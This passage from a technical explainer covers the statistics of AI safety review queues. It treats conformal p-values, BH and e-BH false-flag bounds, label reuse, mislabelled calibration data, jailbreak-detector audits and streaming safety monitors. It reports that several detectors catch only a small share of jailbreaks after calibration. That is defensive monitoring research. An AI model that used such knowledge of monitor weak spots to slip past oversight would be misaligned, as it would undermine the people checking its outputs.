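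Lee and Ren replace exchangeability with a weaker condition for such data. Whole groups must be exchangeable with one another, and so must the outputs within each group. If the team draws one benign output at random from each of its 40 prompts, those 40 and a benign output from a new prompt are exchangeable, so the new output's p-value, computed against the 40, is valid.

Valid p-values aren't enough for BH, because the new outputs are also grouped by conversation, and those from the same conversation can depend on each other in almost any way. For example, one may tend to score high when the rest score low, so that the queue is short just when it contains a false flag. Lee and Ren construct a case in which this pushes BH far over its target. They instead use e-values, and choose the threshold for each new output without counting any output from its own conversation. With these e-values,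 the e-BH procedure keeps its bound.

The method has two versions. One uses a single random output from each calibration group, so the review queue depends partly on which outputs are drawn. The other uses every output and weights each by one divided by the size of its group, which makes the result stable but loses some power. In both, power depends mainly on the number of groups. With 40 prompts, the largest possible e-value is 41, so e-BH flags nothing unless at least 10,000/41, or 244, outputs qualify.

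The condition also requires that a group's size be independent of its contents. That is doubtful for conversations if users trying to wear down an assistant's resistance keep going for longer. It is simpler to avoid groups in the calibration data by labelling one reply from each of 200 conversations instead of 20 replies from each of ten. The batch would still contain groups, so the team would still need e-BH for a proven bound on the share of false flags.

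### Filtering before the procedure

A company may pass its outputs through a low-compute filter and give the team only the suspicious ones. If the team ranks those against unfiltered calibration outputs, the benign outputs in its batch will rank as more suspicious than they should.

The error can be large when the filter uses the team's own scorer. If it keeps the top 200 of the 1,000 outputs, their p-values don't change, but BH compares the k-th smallest with 0.10 × k/200, which equals 0.50 × k/1,000. The team is then running BH on the full batch at 0.50 instead of the intended 0.10, so up to half of its flags may be false on average. The error is smaller when the filter is only loosely related to the scorer.

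When the filter is a fixed rule, the team can treat it as part of the scorer by giving the lowest possible score to any output it would drop, in both the calibration set and the batch. BH then counts all 1,000 outputs, and the bound is 0.10 again.

A rule like "keep the top 200" is harder to handle because whether an output passes depends on the rest of the batch. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection*, pick calibration items from a labelled set to match the new items that passed. How they pick them depends on how stable the selection rule is, meaning how little its choices change when one item changes. A new item that passed is then exchangeable with the calibration items, and BH bounds the false discovery rate among the new items that passed.

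Matching has a price. If about a fifth of the team's 199 benign outputs would have passed the filter, it has 40 left to calibrate with. The smallest p-value is 1/41, and with a batch of 200 the smallest queue is 49 flags, almost what it was without the filter. (Labels that exist only for outputs that an earlier scorer flagged are the result of a filter too.)

### Wrong labels

Reviewers can mislabel outputs in two ways, which have opposite effects. If a reviewer labels a harmful output benign, it enters the calibration set, usually with a high score. New harmful outputs that score below it then get a p-value of at least 2/200. BH needs 100 outputs at 2/200 to flag them, instead of 50 at 1/200, so one wrong label in 199 can double the smallest possible review queue.

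*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that mistakes of this type make the test conservative in realistic settings, where no adversary has planted them. It proposes spending a small labelling budget to recheck the reference items with the highest outlier scores, and removing only the confirmed outliers. The team could have a second reviewer read the ten benign calibration outputs with the highest scores. Deleting all ten unchecked could make the p-values invalid, because they depend on keeping the genuinely benign outputs in the calibration set.

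Labelling a benign output harmful weakens the guarantee more, especially if reviewers do this to outputs that look alarming. Suppose there were 209 benign outputs and the reviewers labelled the ten with the highest scores harmful. A new benign output outscores the remaining 199 if it ranks among the top 11 of all 210, which has a probability of 5.2 percent, instead of 0.5 percent with correct labels. In a batch with 990 benign outputs, about 52 would outscore all 199, enough to fill a queue that contains no harmful outputs. The second reviewer should therefore also read the outputs labelled harmful, starting with the borderline ones.

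If rereading is too expensive, *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) corrects for errors with weights. For the team's two labels, the weight of an output x is

P(x is truly benign) / P(a reviewer labels x benign)

Suppose reviewers label 5 percent of harmful outputs benign and 10 percent of benign outputs harmful. An output that is 90 percent likely to be harmful but was labelled benign then gets a weight of 0.1/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.74. The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. That assumption fails if reviewers mainly mislabel benign outputs that look alarming, and these are the mistakes that raise the false-flag rate.

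### Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases

Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (2026), assumes that a benign prompt is exchangeable with benign paraphrases of itself. A detector's score for the prompt is then equally likely to hold any rank among the scores of its paraphrases, wherever the prompt came from. This approach therefore doesn't depend on whether testers resemble users.

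Punjabi tested five detectors this way: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The 150 benign prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that detectors tend to reject. At their default cutoffs, the detectors rejected between 5 and 92 percent of the benign paraphrases. Setting a separate cutoff for each prompt from its paraphrases narrowed this range to between 11 and 23 percent. But the share of real jailbreaks they caught fell from between 36 and 100 percent to 42 percent for Llama Guard 4 and between 10 and 14 percent for the other four. Those four caught jailbreaks about as often as the calibrated detectors rejected benign paraphrases.

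A colleague can test the assumption by trying to pick out the new item. If a language model writes the paraphrases, a careful reader may well recognise the one version a person wrote.

Punjabi's method bounds the false positive rate, not the false-flag rate, so when harm is rare, most of the flags in the queue could still be false. A team could bound the false-flag rate without labels by running BH on the paraphrase p-values. But to get p-values as small as 1/200, it would need 199 paraphrases for each of its 1,000 outputs, and its scorer would have to rate 199,000 paraphrases for every batch.

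## Reusing the same labels round after round

A team that runs a review queue for months would like to label its calibration data once and reuse the labels for every batch. This is safe if nothing else changes. In practice, the team revises its scorer, collects verdicts from its reviewers and adjusts its target, and any of these can invalidate the guarantee on the share of false flags.

### One calibration set, many batches

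If the scorer and the 199 benign calibration outputs stay the same, the theorem for a fixed scorer applies to each new batch separately. The false-flag rate is at most 0.10 each month, and the team does not need to correct for the number of batches.

But all the batches use the same calibration set. If each batch is like the earlier one, with 60 harmful outputs that the scorer ranks above all 940 benign ones, the number of false flags depends on the chance that a benign output outscores all 199 calibration outputs. That chance averages 0.5 percent over all the sets a team might draw, but it differs from set to set and stays fixed for as long as the team keeps the same one.

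| Calibration sets at least this unlucky | Chance that a benign output outscores all 199 | False flags per batch | Long-run false share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.35% | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.69% | 7 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.15% | 11 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5% | 14 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 22 | 26% |

The share of false flags averages about 7 percent over all possible calibration sets, so the guarantee holds. But a team whose calibration set falls in the bottom row still sends its reviewers about 22 false flags in every batch, and later batches won't offset them. If the team draws a new calibration set each quarter, a bad draw affects three months instead of the whole year.

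Yang and colleagues found a smaller spread in their inventory simulation. They wanted an 81.8 percent probability that three stock levels along a supply chain would all be sufficient. Over 100 repetitions, their method met that target on average, but the actual probability was lower in 45 repetitions and was 79.5 percent or less in about ten. The spread is small because their targets are moderate. A review queue depends on much smaller p-values, which vary far more in relative terms.

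### Revising the scorer between rounds

Suppose the team reads January's queue, rewrites its judge prompt to avoid the most common false flags, and calibrates the new version on the same 199 benign outputs. The new prompt depends on those outputs even though nobody has reread them, because they affected which January outputs reached the queue and therefore how the team rewrote the prompt.

Dividing the target by the number of candidates requires listing the candidates in advance, and February's prompt didn't exist in January. The team could still try to count the prompts it might have ended up with. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) generalizes this idea. If everything an analyst has learned from a data set fits into b yes-or-no answers, those answers could have led to at most 2ᵇ different analyses. The chance of an error is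 then at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for one analysis fixed in advance.

For the review queue, this means running BH at q/2ᵇ, which raises the smallest possible queue from 50 flags to 50 × 2ᵇ. The minimum is 800 flags after four answers and 1,600 after five, which is more than the number of outputs in the batch. If a team asks only whether each revision passes a test and stops at the first failure, ten tests have 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024, so the minimum is 50 × 11 = 550 flags.

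January's queue reveals much more than that. Once the new outputs are scored, the calibration set determines only the length of the queue, but that length can be zero or any whole number from 50 to 1,000. Each of these 952 possible lengths could have led to a different prompt.

Symmetric selection fails too, because the team can't tell which prompt it would have written if a February output had been in the calibration set in January. Even a program that revised prompts by a fixed rule couldn't work this out, since it would need verdicts on the alternative January queue, which might contain outputs that no reviewer read.

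### New calibration labels for each revision

As with choosing among scorers, the remedy is to finish the new scorer first and then calibrate it on a new random sample of labelled outputs. The bound then holds again, and the old calibration outputs can be added to the data for training and choosing scorers.

Yang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their staged decisions, though their stages are successive conditions on the same case rather than successive months, and the result concerns coverage rather than false flags. They give each stage its own *fold*, a separate part of the calibration data. The score for a stage may use earlier folds but not the current one. Even if the score is refitted at every stage, the probability that a new case meets all the conditions so far is at least its target.

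They also show that, after a refit, a threshold that is valid for every score the old cases could have produced must be at least as cautious as one based on the new cases alone. With no new cases, the only valid threshold is infinite. If the review team revised its scorer using the 199 benign outputs and then labelled 50 new ones, it could rely only on the 50, and its smallest possible queue would be 197 flags.

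Yang and colleagues compared three ways of using the calibration data. The figures below are the probabilities that a new case meets every condition.

| Use of the calibration data | Inventory simulation, target 81.8% | Constructed test, target 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All cases reused at every stage | 82.0% | 24.4% |
| A separate fold for each stage | 82.0% | 27.3% |
| Five random divisions into folds, keeping the most cautious threshold | 84.7% | 43.7% |

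The first row repeats the earlier results for reusing the same labels. Separate folds met both targets. Dividing the data five times is safe but can be far too cautious.

Separate folds use up data quickly. With ten stages and 300 calibration cases, at least one stage had no finite threshold in 33 of 50 runs with refitted scores. If the review team divided its 199 benign labels among four revisions, each revision would get about 50 and the smallest queue would be around 200 flags. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping one fold while the scores stay the same and starting a new one after each refit. A review team with 1 percent harm in its traffic would then label about 201 random outputs per revision and none in between.

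### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues had addressed a broader problem, which was how to consult one held-out data set many times without fitting the analysis to its peculiarities. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each data point a number between 0 and 1. It could give 1 to each benign output that a scorer wrongly flags and 0 to the rest.
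2. The algorithm compares the function's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
3. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out data points, as long as the analyst's functions overfit no more than a quadratic number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as a limit of the method.

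The proof requires far more data than the review team has. Suppose the noise is typically one percentage point and the budget allows for ten overfitted functions. The team would then need 20,000 held-out data points, by the simpler of the two sample-size formulas, to keep any given held-out average within ten percentage points of the truth with 95 percent probability. Even then, the guarantee is about averages, whereas BH may depend on the single highest calibration score.

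The noise works because it makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that changing one data point barely changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues prove that such answers reveal only a limited amount about the data, and their bound can be applied to conformal calibration. If the team asks a single question about its 199 benign outputs, gets an answer with typical noise of 25 percentage points, and uses it to choose a scorer, the bound on its false-flag rate rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. With so few labels, enough noise to protect the calibration makes the answer almost useless. A team with tens of thousands of red-team labels could instead use Thresholdout to compare scorers for months and then calibrate the one it chooses on new labels.

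### Verdicts on flagged outputs only

Adding reviewers' verdicts to the calibration set requires no extra labelling, but it biases the set. Reviewers read only the flagged outputs, so the benign outputs they label are the ones with the highest scores.

Suppose the team runs ten batches, each with 60 harmful outputs, and reviewers find 600 harmful outputs and 50 false flags in the queues. The team adds the 50 to its 199 benign calibration outputs. A new harmful output then arrives that outscores all of the original 199 but only half of the 50. Its p-value was 1/200, or 0.005, before the additions. Now it is

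(1 + 25) / (199 + 50 + 1) = 26/250 = 0.104

which is above 0.10, so BH can never flag it. Yet the ten batches contained 9,400 benign outputs, of which only those 25 scored higher. Against all 9,599 benign outputs the p-value would be 26/9,600, or 0.0027. The additions let about half a percent of the benign traffic make up a fifth of the calibration set.

This mistake on its own reduces power, but after retraining it can produce too many false flags. Suppose the team trains a new scorer that learns to give those 50 outputs very low scores. They still count in the p-value's denominator but no longer add to its numerator. Even if the original 199 played no part in the training, every p-value for a suspicious output is multiplied by 200/250, so BH in effect runs at 0.125 rather than 0.1.

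The team can correct the distortion by also labelling a random sample of unflagged outputs. The ten batches contained 9,350 of them, all benign in this example. If the team labels 1 in 50, it gets 187 more benign labels, each standing for 50 outputs, while each false flag stands only for itself. With these weights, the weighted p-value for the harmful output is

(1 + 25) / (1 + 50 + 187 × 50) = 26/9,401 = 0.0028

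which nearly matches the value for all the traffic. An output that outscores every labelled benign output gets 1/9,401, so two flags could be enough to fill a queue, compared with 50 before. The false flags that reviewers have already read provide this extra precision at the top of the ranking.

To get a proven bound, the team can use weighted conformalized selection, which requires that an output's chance of being labelled depend only on that output. BH's cutoff breaks this condition because it changes with the rest of the batch, so the team should send every output above a fixed score to review while it collects the labels. Alternatively, the team could pick 20 outputs at random from each batch before running BH, label them all and calibrate only on those. This needs no weights, but it leaves most of the reviewers' verdicts unused and yields about 188 benign labels from ten batches.

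The sample of unflagged outputs is also the team's only direct evidence about harmful outputs it missed. With no harmful outputs among 187 sampled, the 95 percent upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged outputs is 1.6 percent, which would still allow about 150 misses in the ten batches.

### Changing the target after seeing the queue

A team that gets an empty queue at 0.10 may be tempted to try 0.20. Take batches of 20 benign outputs, where any flag is false. With the 199 calibration outputs, BH flags something in 10 percent of such batches at a target of 0.10, in 20 percent at 0.20 and in 40 percent at 0.40. Suppose the team doubles its target until something appears, stopping at 0.40. It then reports a target of 0.10 for the flags in 10 percent of the batches, 0.20 in another 10 percent and 0.40 in a further 20 percent. The average ratio of the false discovery proportion to the reported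 target is

0.10/0.10 + 0.10/0.20 + 0.20/0.40 = 2

For a target fixed beforehand, this average can't exceed 1.

The e-value method of Zhu and Simeone restores that limit for targets chosen afterwards. It offers a series of possible queues, each with an estimate of its false share, and the user picks one by any criterion. A team might ask for the lowest estimate among queues of at least 60 flags, or for the largest expected number of correct flags. By the rule for e-BH, a queue of k flags can carry the estimate

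estimated false share = m / (k × k-th largest e-value)

The e-values come from ratios of scores instead of ranks. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, use the same approach to judge partial answers from language models. For the review team, the formula would be

e = 200 × s(new) / (s(new) + sum of the 199 benign calibration scores)

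where no score is negative. If the new output is benign, its expected share of the total score is 1/200, so its e-value averages 1.

This flexibility can greatly reduce power. If the calibration scores average 0.02, a harmful output with a score of 0.90 gets an e-value of about 37, and a queue of 60 such outputs has an estimated false share of 45 percent. The estimate falls to about 10 percent only if the calibration scores average 0.001. A scorer that gives benign outputs moderate scores would therefore do badly, even if it ranks outputs well.

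Dhillon and colleagues bound a different error, the inclusion of any incorrect answer in the set the user keeps. They require the model that estimates correctness to be trained on data independent of the calibration and test data. Zhu and Simeone's guarantee assumes exchangeability, which would fail if the scorer were chosen using the calibration labels. The freedom to choose the target later therefore does not extend to the scorer.

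*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* gives a limit on the false discovery proportion, the share of flags that are false, in the batch at hand. The limit holds at every cutoff at once with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, so the team may inspect the whole list before deciding where to stop. Benign p-values depend only on ranks, so a computer can simulate them with random numbers. It can draw 1,199 numbers, treat 199 as calibration scores and count how many of the other 1,000 get p-values below each cutoff. After many repetitions, it sets a cap for each cutoff so that no count exceeds its cap in at least 90 percent of the draws. Dividing the cap on false flags at a cutoff by the number of flags there gives the limit on the false discovery proportion.

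The cap is easy to calculate for a single cutoff. In just over 90 percent of draws, at most 12 of 1,000 benign outputs outscore all 199 calibration outputs. If 65 new outputs score that high, the team can say with 90 percent confidence that at most 12/65, or 18 percent, of them are benign. Lowering the cap to 10 percent would take 120 such outputs. A cap that holds at every cutoff at once is looser.

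The 90 percent figure accounts for randomness in drawing both the calibration set and the batch, so a team that reuses an unlucky calibration set may exceed the limit in batch after batch. The method also assumes that the scorer was trained independently of the calibration and test data.

### Outputs judged one at a time

Some teams can't wait for a full batch. If they rerun BH whenever an output arrives, they may have to withdraw earlier flags. For example, with a target of 0.10, BH flags a first output with a p-value of 0.10. If a second output then arrives with a p-value of 0.20, BH flags neither. Liu, Xi and colleagues, in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, found that this kind of withdrawal happened about 5 to 14 times in a stream of 500 simulated items, depending on the model.

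Liu and colleagues' method, OCS-ARC, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, never withdraws a flag, though it can flag an earlier output later. It gives each output j a share γⱼ of a total budget of 1. At each step it finds the largest k for which at least k outputs so far have p-values of at most k × q × γⱼ, and it flags those outputs. New arrivals can only raise k, so every existing flag remains. Liu and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most q at every step if the scorer was trained beforehand and the data are exchangeable. Their p-values count both kinds of label, so the team would have to replace them with p-values that count only benign labels.

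If the team spread the budget evenly over 1,000 outputs and used its usual p-values, it would flag nothing until 50 outputs had outscored the whole calibration set, and would then flag all 50 at once. That delay may be acceptable for a review queue, but the flags would come too late to stop a harmful reply from reaching a user.

OCS-ARC doesn't use reviewers' verdicts. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses the true outcomes, as they become known, to adjust later thresholds and to decide which score works best. For conformal p-values, it bounds the *marginal* false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags. This can differ greatly from the usual false discovery rate. If nine queues in ten are empty and the tenth contains only false flags, the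 usual rate is 0.10 and the marginal rate is 1.

Adding past outputs to the calibration data as they arrive is risky even when all their labels are known. In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, Sale and Ramdas (2025) studied systems that report a range for the true answer only in selected cases, where earlier selections affect the current selection rule. The earlier cases are not exchangeable with the current case because they helped shape that rule and the current case did not. Sale and Ramdas showed that calibrating on all earlier cases fails, as does calibrating only on those that the current rule would select. A more elaborate filter published by Bao and colleagues in 2024 also fails, although they claimed that it guaranteed coverage among selected cases.

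Of the existing methods tested, only calibration on a fixed set of older cases reached the target. That set was independent of the selection rules, and the method used only the cases that the current rule would select. The paper's proposed repair also keeps past cases that would have received the same decision as the current case at every earlier step. This restores the guarantee but leaves few cases. In a simulation with 10 older and 20 recent cases, about 18 percent of the ranges were infinitely wide. These results concern coverage, but the same asymmetry would affect a review team that calibrated on its own recent traffic while letting earlier flags determine which outputs it scored.

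Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, limit the false positive rate instead. Their monitor follows a safety score while a model is writing and raises an alarm as soon as the score crosses a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they use *conformal risk control*, which picks the most sensitive cutoff for which

(false alarms on safe calibration texts + 1) / (number of safe calibration texts + 1) ≤ ε

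With 199 benign texts and a limit ε of 5 percent, the cutoff may cause at most nine false alarms on the calibration set. The monitor decides on each text separately, so it can interrupt a reply at once.

In tests on red-team conversations, the monitor kept false alarms within the limit, but with Llama Guard as the scorer it always caught fewer than 80 percent of the unsafe conversations. On another data set, with a scorer fine-tuned for that task, it caught nearly all the harmful texts.

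Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the false positive rate within its limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. This helps protect a long-running system from an unrepresentative calibration set. If that share is 10 percent, the lowest limit that 199 benign texts can support rises from 0.5 percent to about 1.15 percent.
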